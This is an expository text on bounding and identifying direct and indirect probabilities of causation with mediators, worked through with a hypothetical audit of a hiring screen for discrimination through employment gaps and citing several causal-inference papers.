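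Data from a real experiment can be consistent with a wide range of values. Hashimoto and colleagues reanalyse a Tennessee trial that randomly assigned pupils to regular classes, regular classes with a teacher's aide, or small classes. They ask what share of pupils would score in the bottom quarter in both kinds of regular class but higher in a small one. The results for 5,967 pupils are consistent with any share from 0 to 26.1%. The share is exactly 6.4% if one assumes that each step, from a regular class to one with an aide and from there to a small class, never lowers a pupil's quarter or raises it by more than one. If up to 5% of pupils may break this rule at each step, the share is between 1.4% and 11.4%.

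### The rejection rate in the hybrid case

The direct and indirect PNS depend on the hybrid outcome $Y_{0,M_1}$. No applicant experiences this outcome, so the auditor has to calculate its rate from other rates.

Sequential ignorability makes this possible. It has two parts, both of which apply among people with the same covariates. Group membership must be independent of the applicants' potential gap statuses and potential decisions. The gap status an applicant would have must also be independent of the decisions they would receive at each fixed gap status. The calculation then takes three steps:

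$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y_{0,M_1}=1) &= \sum_m P(Y_{0,m}=1,\; M_1=m) \\
&= \sum_m P(Y_{0,m}=1)\,P(M_1=m) \\
&= \sum_m P(Y=1 \mid X=0, M=m)\,P(M=m \mid X=1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits applicants by the gap status they would have in the protected group. The second uses the independence of gap status and decisions. The third replaces potential outcomes with rates from the records. Statisticians call the result the mediation formula, the same calculation that gave 0.40 for the hiring example.

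The step to the second line requires cross-world independence, meaning that the gap status an applicant would have in the protected group carries no information about how the screen would treat them in the comparison group. Kawakami and Tian state the condition with the same value of the attribute on both sides, which is weaker than the formula requires. No experiment can test the stronger version, because no one belongs to both groups.

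A hidden common cause can make an indirect path appear where none exists. Suppose the screen ignores gaps, but long illnesses cause both gaps and weaker applications. Applicants with gaps would then have higher rejection rates, and these rates could match the hiring table exactly. The formula would still give 0.40 for the hybrid case, although the true figure would be 0.28, the comparison group's ordinary rate. The auditor would report an indirect PNS of 0.12 when the correct value is 0.

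Kawakami and Tian apply their method to a job-training trial and defend the assumption partly by noting that the trial assigned training at random. Random assignment supports only the part about treatment, because no one assigned the mediator, which was participants' confidence in their job search. For a protected attribute, even the part about treatment lacks this support. Family wealth, for example, is associated with race and can affect both gaps and applications, so the auditor has to decide whether to adjust for it as a common cause or not adjust for it because it is a consequence of race. The records also cover only people who applied. If the attribute discourages all but the strongest candidates from applying, the protected group's rejection rate will understate its disadvantage.

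Software auditors can remove any hidden confounding between gaps and decisions by adjusting for all the program's other inputs, because a program responds only to the inputs it receives. But the attribute may affect those inputs too. If it reduces an applicant's years of experience, then experience is another mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the influence the auditor wants to measure.

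### From rates to shares of people

The auditor has three rates, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.55, but still needs to know how the outcomes combine within each person. To identify the total PNS, Tian and Pearl assume monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Under this assumption, the total PNS equals the average effect, 0.27.

The path-specific measures need a longer ordering, $Y_0 \le Y_{0,M_1} \le Y_1$ for every applicant. This means that no rejected member of the comparison group would pass if they had the gap status they would have in the protected group, and that no one the screen rejects in this hybrid case would pass as a full member of the protected group. The ordering removes four of the eight combinations, exactly the number of missing constraints:

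| $Y_0$ | $Y_{0,M_1}$ | $Y_1$ | Share | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | $0.28$ | always rejected |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | $0.40 - 0.28$ | indirect PNS |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | $0.55 - 0.40$ | direct PNS |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | $1 - 0.55$ | never rejected |

These figures match those from the known cut-offs for population A. With the other hybrid, $Y_{1,M_0}$, and the matching ordering, $Y_0 \le Y_{1,M_0} \le Y_1$, the rates again give a direct PNS of 0.12 and an indirect PNS of 0.15.

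Kawakami and Tian's general formulas also cover cases where the rates come in a different order. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the rejection rates without and with the attribute, and let $h$ be the rate in the hybrid case $Y_{0,M_1}$. For a yes/no decision, the formulas are:

$$\text{direct PNS} = \max\{\,r_1 - \max(r_0, h),\; 0\,\}$$

$$\text{indirect PNS} = \max\{\,\min(r_1, h) - r_0,\; 0\,\}$$

$$\text{controlled direct PNS}(m) = \max\{\,P(Y=1 \mid X=1, M=m) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0, M=m),\; 0\,\}$$

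The last formula follows Kawakami and Tian's Lemma 1. Their Theorem 1 has a minimum instead of the maximum. This must be a slip, because the minimum would be zero whenever the screen disfavours the protected group.

The proof lines people up by their noise terms. Under monotonicity, each potential outcome corresponds to a cut-off on this line, and the screen rejects everyone below it. A direct case is a person between two of these cut-offs, so the share of direct cases is a difference between two rates. If the cut-offs come in the wrong order, no one lies between them and the formula returns zero.

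The auditor should apply the formulas separately to each combination of covariate values and then average the results, because Kawakami and Tian's assumption allows the direction of the effect to differ between these groups. Suppose an attribute raises the rejection rate by 10 percentage points among younger applicants and lowers it by 10 among older ones, in two groups of equal size. The correct PNS is 0.05, but pooling everyone first would give zero.

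Under the same assumptions, the data also determine the direct and indirect PN and PS. Including the applicant's actual gap status in the evidence requires a further assumption, that the mediator only rises or only falls along the same ranking that orders applicants' outcomes. Kawakami and Tian note that even the standard linear model of mediation violates this assumption.

### A stronger ordering than the formulas need

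Kawakami and Tian's monotonicity assumption requires a single order of applicants that holds for all four outcomes ($Y_0$, $Y_1$ and both hybrids). The hiring example violates this assumption. Suppose one applicant has rank 25 and would never have a gap, while another has rank 50 and would have one only as a member of the protected group. With the direct path alone, the cut-off for both is 30, so the screen rejects the first applicant and accepts the second. With the indirect path alone, the cut-offs are 20 and 60, so it accepts the first and rejects the second. No single order fits both hybrids, but the formulas still give the right answers because they never compare the two.

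The full assumption would also have the odd consequence that the screen would reject exactly the same people in both hybrids, since both have a rejection rate of 0.40. Of the 27 affected applicants in every 100, either path alone would be enough to reject 12, and it would take both paths together to reject the other 15. No one's rejection would depend on one path only, so the division into direct and indirect would be a matter of convention for all 27. Even when the hybrid rates differ, the full assumption can't hold in a population where some people are affected only by the direct path and others only by the indirect path.

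A weaker condition is enough. If the attribute never prevents a gap, a gap never helps an applicant, and the attribute never helps an applicant whose gap status stays fixed, then both three-step orderings follow, and the hybrids can differ in either direction. The hiring example satisfies this condition, and an auditor can examine the condition's three parts one at a time. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) similarly assumes that no mechanism is ever preventive to calculate the probability that a factor is the root cause of an outcome. That measure also requires independence across worlds and no confounding.

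### The same numbers as average effects

When both paths push towards rejection, each path-specific PNS equals an average effect. The indirect PNS, $0.40 - 0.28$, is the natural indirect effect. The direct PNS, $0.55 - 0.40$, is the average direct effect under the convention that makes the two effects sum to the total. An auditor who has already calculated these effects doesn't need to calculate the PNS separately. Two screens will rank the same way on either measure, and any threshold for discrimination will give the same verdict.

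An average indirect effect of 0.12 is a net figure, but under monotonicity 0.12 is also the indirect PNS, which means that 12 in every 100 people would be rejected because of the attribute and that the gap would be enough to cause the rejection. This interpretation depends entirely on monotonicity. Population B has the same rates, so the formulas would again give 0.15 and 0.12, although its true direct and indirect PNS are 0.24 and 0.16.

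### When the paths oppose each other

The formulas and the averages differ when one path favours the protected group. Suppose the cut-offs stay the same, but 40% of the comparison group and 20% of the protected group now have gaps. Of every 100 applicants, 60 would never have a gap, 20 would always have one, and 20 would have one only as members of the comparison group. The rejection rate is 0.36 without the attribute and 0.40 with it, and the hybrid rate is 0.28.

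| | Average effect | PNS from the formulas | True PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Indirect | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The attribute causes 10 rejections in every 100 applicants and prevents 6, but the formulas indicate a small, entirely direct problem that affects only 4. The screen's higher cut-offs harm 6 of the applicants who never have a gap and 4 of those who always do, while 6 others escape rejection because the attribute spares them a gap. The average effects do show that the two paths have opposite effects. If gaps occurred for 50% of the comparison group, both groups would have a rejection rate of 0.40 and the formulas would return zero for every part, even though the attribute would still cause 9 rejections in every 100 applicants and prevent 9 others.

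The cut-offs violate monotonicity here. If it held, the ordering would be $Y_{0,M_1} \le Y_0 \le Y_1$, and the attribute would cause exactly 4 rejections. Another 8 applicants would be rejected in either group but would pass in the hybrid case. They would have passed with fewer gaps if the screen hadn't also used gender. The formulas for the PNS would still leave them out because they would also have failed as members of the comparison group.

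A zero therefore doesn't mean a path is inactive. Kawakami and Tian give the same warning about their job-training data, where the direct part came out as zero.

### Whether a protected attribute works in one direction

Monotonicity is easiest to defend for treatments that someone designed to help. Kawakami and Tian argue that job training is unlikely to push anyone's depression score above the threshold. They don't argue that monotonicity holds for a protected attribute, which isn't designed to help and can affect people through many mechanisms.

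Each part of the weaker condition can fail in hiring. A screen trained on past decisions might favour women for some jobs and men for others. In the recidivism audit, changing only the recorded race moved predictions in both directions, which is evidence of such a mixture. The attribute can also prevent gaps. If women are the protected group, some men will have gaps from compulsory military service that they would have avoided as women. Finally, a gap can help an applicant who used it to earn a degree.

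*Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for causal inference, points out that causal diagrams can't express monotonicity directly. An arrow from gender to the decision shows that gender can affect the decision, but not that the effect has the same direction for everyone.

Tian and Pearl derive a test of monotonicity that compares an experiment with ordinary records. If monotonicity holds, the overall rejection rate in the records must lie between the two rates in the experiment. If it doesn't, either monotonicity is false or the experiment and the records come from different populations. But without confounding, the overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, so data pass whenever the protected group's rate is higher. Population B passes even though it violates monotonicity, since the attribute prevents rejection for 13 in every 100 of its members.

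An auditor with access to the program can do a better check by running each application four times, once with each combination of group and gap status, to see whether either disadvantage ever helps. If the attribute doesn't affect the other inputs, the auditor can also get the controlled direct PNS by counting results from these runs, without assuming monotonicity. The runs can't show whether the attribute ever prevents a gap, because that depends on applicants' lives and not on the program.

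Monotonicity is even harder to satisfy when the screen has a random element. Watson and Beckers show that every kind of applicant must then be either certain to be rejected with the attribute or certain to be accepted without it. They propose a weaker condition, that the attribute never lowers anyone's chance of rejection, but this generally yields only a range of values, the lowest of which is the value under monotonicity.

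### The extra assumption for two mediators

A second mediator, such as the automated interview rating $N$, requires stronger assumptions. Sequential ignorability must now rule out hidden common causes of the gap and the rating, and of the rating and the decision. Kawakami and Tian's monotonicity assumption must order sixteen nested outcomes instead of four. In their simulations, the error grew as the violation of monotonicity grew.

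To separate the path through the gap alone from the path through the gap and then the rating, the method relies on the outcome $Y_{0,M_1,N_{0,M_0}}$. In this outcome, the decision depends on the gap status an applicant would have in the protected group, but the rating depends on the gap status they would have in the comparison group. The auditor therefore needs to know how $M_0$ and $M_1$ pair up within each person, but records show only one of them.

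Earlier work obtained this pairing by assuming that the mediator follows a normal distribution. Kawakami and Tian assume instead that the mediator is strictly monotonic in its noise term, so in both groups it always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. Each person's mediator value would then be at the same percentile in either group. Suppose $M$ is the total length of an applicant's gaps, with a median of ten months in the protected group and four in the comparison group. An applicant in the protected group with ten months of gaps would have had four months in the comparison group.

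Strict monotonicity requires a continuous mediator, so a yes/no gap doesn't qualify. Gap length doesn't either if many applicants have no gaps, because they all share the value zero. For a yes/no gap, ordinary monotonicity could determine the pairing instead. If the attribute never prevents a gap, the 50 in every 100 applicants who would have one if they were in the protected group include all 20 who would have one if they were in the comparison group.

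The direct path and the path through the rating alone don't need this assumption, because their outcomes use the same gap status throughout. For the two paths that begin with the gap, how plausible the assumption is depends on what causes gaps. If women's longest gaps come from childcare and men's from layoffs, a person with an insecure job and no children could have one of the longest gaps as a man and one of the shortest as a woman.

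## Bounds when the assumptions are dropped

An auditor who can't defend monotonicity can still report bounds, the lowest and highest values of the PNS that fit the data. In the hiring example, the bounds on the total PNS depend on one unknown number.

### The range for the total

Let $s$ be the share of applicants whom the screen would reject only without the attribute. The two rejection rates, 0.55 with the attribute and 0.28 without it, then determine the other three shares:

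| Response type | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Always rejected | $0.28 - s$ |
| Rejected only with the attribute | $0.27 + s$ |
| Rejected only without it | $s$ |
| Never rejected | $0.45 - s$ |

No share can be negative, so $s$ lies between 0 and 0.28, and the PNS lies between 0.27 and 0.55. At the upper limit, everyone the screen would reject as a member of the comparison group would pass as a member of the protected group. The value of $s$ is 0 in population A and 0.13 in population B.

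The Fréchet inequalities, which limit how much two events can overlap, give the same range. The screen would reject 55% of applicants with the attribute and accept 72% without it. These shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of applicants must be in both sets. The overlap also can't exceed the smaller share, 55%. With $r_1$ and $r_0$ for the rejection rates with and without the attribute, Tian and Pearl prove that the tightest bounds without confounding are

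$$\max\{0,\; r_1 - r_0\} \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min\{r_1,\; 1 - r_0\}.$$

When the attribute raises the rejection rate, the lower bound on the total PNS is the average effect, which is also its value under monotonicity. An auditor who wrongly assumes monotonicity can therefore understate the total PNS but not overstate it.

Dividing the limits by 0.55 puts PN between 0.49 and 1, so the data are compatible with the attribute having caused every rejection in the protected group. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, and that PN must then exceed one half. Here the relative risk is $0.55/0.28 = 1.96$, just below that threshold, although PN could still be far above one half.

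Confounding adds unknowns to the calculation. Tian and Pearl divide the population into eight types, according to each person's two potential outcomes and actual group. Records and experiments determine certain sums of the eight types' shares of the population, and the PNS is the sum of two of these shares. Because the PNS and the constraints are linear in the shares, linear programming can find the lowest and highest values of the PNS. These values occur at corners of the region the constraints permit, so a computer can list the corners and derive formulas for the bounds from them.

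If the auditor has only records and can't rule out confounding, the bounds are wide. The identity linking PN, PS and the PNS implies that the PNS can't exceed the combined share of rejected members of the protected group and accepted members of the comparison group. If the two groups are equally large, that share is 63.5%, so the PNS lies between 0 and 0.635. PN can take any value from 0 to 1. Assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow either range, because the average effect is unknown.

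Combining records with an experiment can narrow the bounds. In a hypothetical drug trial that Watson and Beckers analyse, 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it. The trial alone implies that between 28% and 49% would recover only with the drug. In separate records, 28% of patients took the drug and recovered, while 16% did not take it and did not recover. Everyone who would recover only with the drug must belong to one of these two groups, so the upper bound falls to 44%.

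### The ranges for the direct and indirect parts

Kawakami and Tian's direct and indirect PNS each require three events to occur together. Three events must overlap by at least the sum of their probabilities minus 2, and can't overlap by more than the smallest probability. The hybrid rate of 0.40 supplies the missing figure:

| Measure | Accepted without the attribute | Hybrid case | Rejected with the attribute | Sum minus 2 | Range |
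|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct PNS | 0.72 | accepted, 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.13 | 0 to 0.55 |
| Indirect PNS | 0.72 | rejected, 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0 to 0.40 |

These ranges don't establish that either path matters, even though the attribute must cause at least 27 in every 100 applicants to be rejected. But the ranges are based only on the three overall rates and don't account for how the screen treats applicants with and without gaps.

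In the hiring example, the noise that determines gaps is independent of the noise that determines decisions. The screen's rejection rates are therefore the same among applicants who would never have a gap, those who always would, and those whose gap status depends on the attribute. Let $d$ be the share for whom the attribute prevents a gap. Since 20% of applicants would have a gap as members of the comparison group, $d$ lies between 0 and 0.2. Applying the Fréchet inequalities separately to each gap type gives:

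| Gap in the comparison group | Gap in the protected group | Share of applicants | Proportion who are direct cases | Proportion who are indirect cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | $0.5 - d$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 |
| yes | yes | $0.2 - d$ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |
| no | yes | $0.3 + d$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| yes | no | $d$ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 |

Some applicants would have a gap only as members of the protected group. A direct case among them would pass in the comparison group both without a gap (probability 0.8) and with one (0.4), but would fail in the protected group with a gap (0.8). These probabilities add up to 2, so the proportion of direct cases among these applicants could be 0. It can't exceed 0.4, the smallest of the three.

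Multiplying each proportion by its share and adding the results gives the limits:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lowest direct} &= 0.1(0.5-d) + 0.2(0.2-d) = 0.09 - 0.3d\\
\text{highest direct} &= 0.3(0.5-d) + 0.4(0.2-d) + 0.4(0.3+d) + 0.3d = 0.35\\
\text{lowest indirect} &= 0.2(0.3+d) = 0.06 + 0.2d\\
\text{highest indirect} &= 0.6(0.3+d) + 0.2d = 0.18 + 0.8d
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct part is lowest at 0.03, when $d = 0.2$. The indirect part is lowest at 0.06, when $d = 0$, and highest at 0.34, when $d = 0.2$. For each limit, all the gap types can reach the required extremes at once in some possible population, so these ranges can't be narrowed without more information.

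Two kinds of information would narrow the bounds considerably. The first is that the attribute never prevents a gap, which sets $d$ to 0. The second is the results of the four program runs described earlier, one for each combination of group and gap status. If the program uses the cut-offs from population A, these results leave $d$ as the only unknown. The direct part is then $0.15 - 0.1d$ and the indirect part is $0.12 + 0.4d$.

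| What the auditor knows or assumes | Direct PNS | Indirect PNS | Total PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three overall rates | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Independent noise | 0.03 to 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Independent noise, and the attribute never prevents a gap | 0.09 to 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| Independent noise, and the results of the program runs | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
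| Monotonicity | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In this example, access to the program removes most of the uncertainty. If the auditor can also show that the attribute never prevents a gap, they can calculate the exact values without assuming anything about how the program treats people.

### Path-specific harm

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, bound a closely related set of measures without assuming monotonicity. They define harm as the share of people whose outcome a treatment makes worse. If the treatment is the protected attribute and the worse outcome is rejection, total harm is the total PNS. Their direct and indirect harm follow an applicant through two steps, which change first the group and then the gap status:

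$$\text{direct harm} = P(Y_0 = 0,\; Y_{1,M_0} = 1)$$

$$\text{indirect harm} = P(Y_{1,M_0} = 0,\; Y_1 = 1)$$

In population A, these are 0.12 and 0.15, the same as the two parts of the PNS when $Y_{1,M_0}$ is the hybrid case. The measures differ when the paths oppose each other, because direct harm also includes people whose failure the indirect path prevents. In the earlier example where the attribute made gaps less common, the total PNS was 0.10, all of it direct, while direct harm was 0.14. The additional 4 in every 100 applicants would fail if only the screen's treatment of their group changed, but they pass because the attribute also prevents them from having a gap.

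Direct and indirect harm can therefore add up to more than total harm. Yan and colleagues give an extreme example with two groups of equal size. In the first group, the direct path harms everyone and the indirect path undoes the harm. In the second, the direct path helps everyone and the indirect path cancels the benefit. Direct and indirect harm are both 0.5, yet total harm is 0. An auditor concerned about a discriminatory rule might want to count people it harms even when another path undoes the harm, but these measures don't divide the PNS into direct and indirect parts.

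The method assumes sequential ignorability and overlap. Overlap requires that people with the same covariates appear in both treatment groups and that the mediator values being compared occur in both. The method's bounds, known as Makarov bounds, also apply to outcomes on a scale. Suppose 50% of people would score below some threshold with the treatment and 30% without it. Then at least 20% must score lower because of the treatment. The lower bound on this share is the largest such difference across all thresholds, and a similar calculation gives the upper bound.

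A yes/no decision has only one threshold, so the bounds reduce to Fréchet bounds. In the hiring example, they are 0.12 to 0.40 for direct harm and 0.15 to 0.55 for indirect harm. Yan and colleagues prove that these bounds are the tightest possible given the distributions of the two outcomes being compared. But their assumptions also allow calculating the bounds separately for applicants with and without a gap in the comparison group, which lowers the upper limit for direct harm to $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.32$.

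The paper doesn't give bounds for Kawakami and Tian's direct and indirect PNS, which involve three potential outcomes jointly. If one changes the gap status before the group, so that the hybrid is $Y_{0,M_1}$, the upper limits on harm also apply to Kawakami and Tian's two parts. The lower limits don't, because the other path might reverse the harm for some of the people counted as harmed along one path. Yan and colleagues describe their work as the first to decompose harm by path, although Rubinstein and colleagues, and Kawakami and Tian, had already divided closely related probabilities.

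A simple estimate of the bounds from a sample is biased, because taking the largest of many noisy differences tends to select those inflated by noise. To reduce this bias, Yan and colleagues split the data and fit models of the treatment, mediator and outcome on one part at a time. They use these models to calculate a corrected score for each person in the remaining data, designed so that small errors in the models largely cancel out. They then train a neural network to predict the scores from the covariates and use it to find the threshold with the largest difference for each person. The final estimate averages the corrected scores at these thresholds.

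They tested the method on 300 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each. With three covariates, the results were:

| Path | True share harmed | Bounds from the true distributions | Average width, simple estimate | Average width, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.410 | 0.220 to 0.450 | 0.368 | 0.307 |
| Indirect | 0.223 | 0.177 to 0.797 | 0.917 | 0.722 |
| Total | 0.220 | 0.082 to 0.333 | 0.371 | 0.292 |

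The average effects were beneficial along both paths, even though the direct path harmed 41% of people. After an allowance for sampling error, the corrected intervals contained the true bounds in every run, while the simple intervals for total harm did so in only 7% of runs. The corrected estimator also did better with five and ten covariates and in two nonlinear simulations, but its intervals for indirect harm were still too wide to be very useful.

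The method's confidence intervals require that the largest difference between the two distributions not be exactly zero for any sizeable set of people. This condition is awkward for an audit because a screen that ignored the attribute for some kinds of applicants would violate it.

Yan and colleagues also apply their method to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The mediator is neighbourhood poverty and the outcome is adults' psychological distress. They estimate that the offer directly harmed between 32% and 46% of participants, or at least 27% after allowing for sampling error. The estimated range for indirect harm is 4% to 94%.

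As in the job-training trial, no one assigned the mediator at random, so the estimates still depend on neighbourhood poverty and distress having no hidden common cause. They also depend heavily on which version of the estimator is used, even though both versions estimate the same quantity. The simple version gives a lower limit of 12% for direct harm.

Yan and colleagues say they study harm from an intervention, not disparities due to a protected attribute, and their paper contains no fairness application.

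### Covariates and partial causal diagrams

Covariates narrow the bounds when they help to predict the decision. Suppose half of the applicants are younger and half are older, and the screen's rejection rates depend on age:

| Applicants | With the attribute | Without it | Range for the PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Older | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.35 |

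The overall rates are the same as before, but the upper limit falls from 0.55 to 0.35. The screen rejects few younger applicants in either group, so the attribute can't cause many rejections among them. The lower limit would rise if the attribute increased rejections in one age group and reduced them in the other.

This calculation is valid only for covariates that the attribute doesn't affect, such as age. So it can't be used with mediators, which may make up much of a job application.

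*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) gives a linear program for combining information about covariates. An auditor who uses it needs to know that the attribute doesn't affect the covariates, but doesn't need a complete causal diagram. The covariates can also come from separate datasets. For example, one might record applicants' ages and another their regions of birth, even if no dataset records both.

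In tests on 1,000 randomly generated distributions for each number of covariates, the program reduced the average width of the bounds on the PNS from 0.214 to 0.162 with one covariate. With six, the average width fell from 0.397 to 0.317, but most of that reduction came from the best single covariate, which alone brought it down to 0.325.

Information about a mediator narrowed the bounds even less. In a simulation with one confounder and one mediator, the average width was 0.283 without either, 0.242 with the confounder and 0.231 with both. The mediator improved the bounds in only 245 of the 1,000 distributions. Using it also requires constraints that multiply unknown shares, which makes the problem nonlinear. A solver may then stop at a local optimum and return a range that is too narrow.

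Xie and Li bound only the total PNS. Their program includes each person's potential mediator values but not the nested outcomes that define the direct and indirect parts. In the hiring example, knowing how gaps affect decisions narrows the ranges for these two parts but leaves the range for the total at 0.27 to 0.55.

### Evidence about the mediator in an individual case

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, show that evidence about the mediator in the case at hand seldom adds much support for a causal claim. They assume conditions that favour the investigator: the cause acts only through a known chain of mediators, there is no confounding, and the probabilities at every step are known exactly.

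In one example, a child named Ann took a medicine and is healthy. The medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that Ann is healthy because she took it is between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the medicine works through a long series of similar steps, and tests confirm that each step occurred in Ann's case. Even with arbitrarily many steps, the lower limit rises only to 0.58.

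The gain is small because each additional step is another place where the causal chain may have broken. With five steps, each would need an average effect of about 0.8 to produce the overall effect of one third. The probability that a given step caused the next would then be at least 0.89, but the lower limit for the whole chain would be only $0.89^5$, or about 0.56.

The highest lower limit that any chain can give in Ann's case is two thirds. A chain gives this limit if a prescription is the only way to obtain the medicine and the medicine makes every sick child healthy. Once the investigator knows that Ann took the medicine, the only uncertainty is whether she would have been healthy without it. One third of children without the medicine are healthy, so the probability that Ann is healthy because of the prescription is exactly two thirds.

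Negative evidence can be conclusive. If Ann had a prescription but never took the medicine, the prescription can't have caused her recovery. Similarly, if a screen uses postcodes but not race, finding that a rejected applicant lives in a high-scoring area rules out race as a cause of the rejection, as long as belonging to the protected group never leads anyone to live in a better-scoring area. Evidence that the applicant lives in a low-scoring area raises the lower limit only modestly.

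Dawid and colleagues find that covariates can narrow the bounds much more than mediators can. But they don't consider cases with both a direct and an indirect path, which are the usual concern in an audit.

### Allowing a few exceptions to monotonicity

An auditor who thinks monotonicity is nearly true can allow a few exceptions, as Hashimoto and colleagues do for the Tennessee class-size trial by adding constraints to the linear program. For the hiring example, suppose that at most 5% of applicants violate the ordering $Y_0 \le Y_{0,M_1} \le Y_1$. Solving the equations for the eight combinations of outcomes gives:

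| Measure | No exceptions | At most 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct PNS | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Indirect PNS | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Total PNS | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.32 |

Each percentage point of exceptions can move either part by one point in either direction, so either part, unlike the total, can be smaller than its value under monotonicity. With 5% exceptions, the direct part could be larger or smaller than the indirect part, so the auditor couldn't tell which path accounts for more rejections.

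Exceptions to monotonicity matter more for measures that describe a small set of people. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse records of 219 Portuguese pupils, assuming no confounding within this group. They ask what share of the pupils who studied for more than ten hours a week and got a high mark would have missed that mark with less study. Without monotonicity, the share could be anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. If studying for more than ten hours instead of five to ten never lowers a pupil's mark, the upper limit is 57.5%. If up to 0.5% of pupils can break this rule, and up to 0.5% can break a similar rule for shorter study times, the upper limit rises to 78.3%.

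Such a small allowance can have a large effect because the exceptions might all be among the few pupils in question. The same can happen with PN in an audit where the protected group is a small fraction of the applicants.

### Decisions with a random element

The bounds so far are easiest to interpret if each applicant has a fixed response type. Watson and Beckers prove that the bounds that need no further assumptions stay the same when outcomes remain random after all their causes are fixed. But the PNS then also includes differences due to chance.

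Suppose a screen ignores the attribute and rejects each applicant with probability one half. The PNS is then the rejection rate with the attribute times the acceptance rate without it, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, even though the attribute does not affect anyone's chance of rejection. Watson and Beckers note that a completely ineffective drug also has a positive probability of harm in this sense. If the randomness comes from a program's random number generator, an auditor can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs.

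When decisions are random, one can also assume the weaker form of monotonicity that Watson and Beckers propose, in which the attribute never lowers anyone's chance of rejection. This assumption reduces the upper limit on the total PNS in the hiring example from 0.55 to 0.44, and the lower limit is 0.27. At 0.44, the attribute decides the outcome for 27% of applicants, and the other 73% have a 38% chance of rejection whichever group they are in. The part of the PNS above 0.27 is then due to chance.

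Another option is to assume that no one's decision is close to certain. If every applicant in the hiring example has at least a 10% chance of acceptance and of rejection in either group, the PNS lies between 0.33 and 0.48. The lower limit exceeds the average effect because chance must now account for part of the PNS.

Watson and Beckers tested this kind of assumption on census data about education and income, after removing age to create a hidden confounder. When they used the true minimum chance in their fitted model, about 12%, the bounds on the PNS narrowed from a width of 0.161 to 0.030. They call the 12% figure optimistic, because real hidden factors would probably bring some people's chances closer to 0 or 1. If the assumed minimum is too high, the bounds may not contain the true value. Their results cover only a cause and an outcome, without a mediator.

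### Hidden common causes

The ranges for the direct and indirect parts have all relied on the hybrid rate of 0.40, which the auditor can calculate only if no hidden factor affects both gaps and decisions. Suppose such a factor may exist but the attribute itself is still unconfounded. An indirect case must have a different gap status in each group, which can happen in two ways:

- The applicant would pass without a gap in the comparison group and fail with one in the protected group. Only 40% of applicants would fail with a gap in the protected group, so this share is at most 0.40.
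- The applicant would pass with a gap in the comparison group and fail without one in the protected group. Only 8% would pass with a gap in the comparison group, so this share is at most 0.08.

The indirect PNS therefore lies between 0 and 0.48, and the direct PNS between 0 and 0.55. Monotonicity fixes the total PNS at 0.27, but the hybrid rate could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.55, so either path could account for all of the total or none of it. Each percentage point of error in the hybrid rate moves one point of the total from one path to the other.

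Sensitivity analysis narrows such ranges by limiting how strong the hidden factor can be. In *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023), Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel derived bounds on the average direct, indirect and spurious effects of a protected attribute for a given strength of confounding. They also trained neural networks to make predictions that keep the worst case within a chosen limit. Because their measures are averages, harm to some people is still offset by benefit to others. The 2026 paper on path-specific harm, which they also co-authored, counts the people harmed but assumes no hidden confounding.

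Watson and Beckers combine both elements for the total PNS. They assume that no hidden factor changes anyone's probability of treatment by more than a chosen amount, $\delta$. They illustrate this with data from a job-training trial, treating participants' earlier depression as hidden. When $\delta$ was set to its true value of about 0.0125, the bounds on PN, PS and the PNS were about 40% narrower than those without the assumption. The data can show that a chosen $\delta$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. Watson and Beckers therefore suggest reporting the bounds for a range of $\delta$ values.

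For a protected attribute, a small $\delta$ means that hidden background factors hardly predict who belongs to the protected group. This is more plausible for gender than for race, which is associated with family wealth and place of birth. The method needs rejection rates from an experiment as well as ordinary records, but no one can randomly assign applicants' gender or race. Randomising the attribute recorded in a file wouldn't supply these rates, because it captures only the direct path.

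## Estimation, simulations and first applications to data

The hiring example has so far used exact rejection rates. A real audit has a limited number of records, so its rates have sampling error, which affects every measure calculated from them.

### From records to estimates

When the attribute, mediator and decision each take only a few values, Kawakami and Tian estimate every rate by counting. Suppose an auditor has records of 500 applicants from each group, and the counts happen to match the hiring example exactly:

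| | Without a gap | Of these, rejected | With a gap | Of these, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 400 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Protected group | 250 | 75 | 250 | 200 |

The overall rejection rates are $140/500 = 0.28$ and $275/500 = 0.55$, and the mediation formula gives a hybrid rate of $250/500 \times 80/400 + 250/500 \times 60/100 = 0.40$. The direct PNS is therefore 0.15 and the indirect PNS 0.12, as before.

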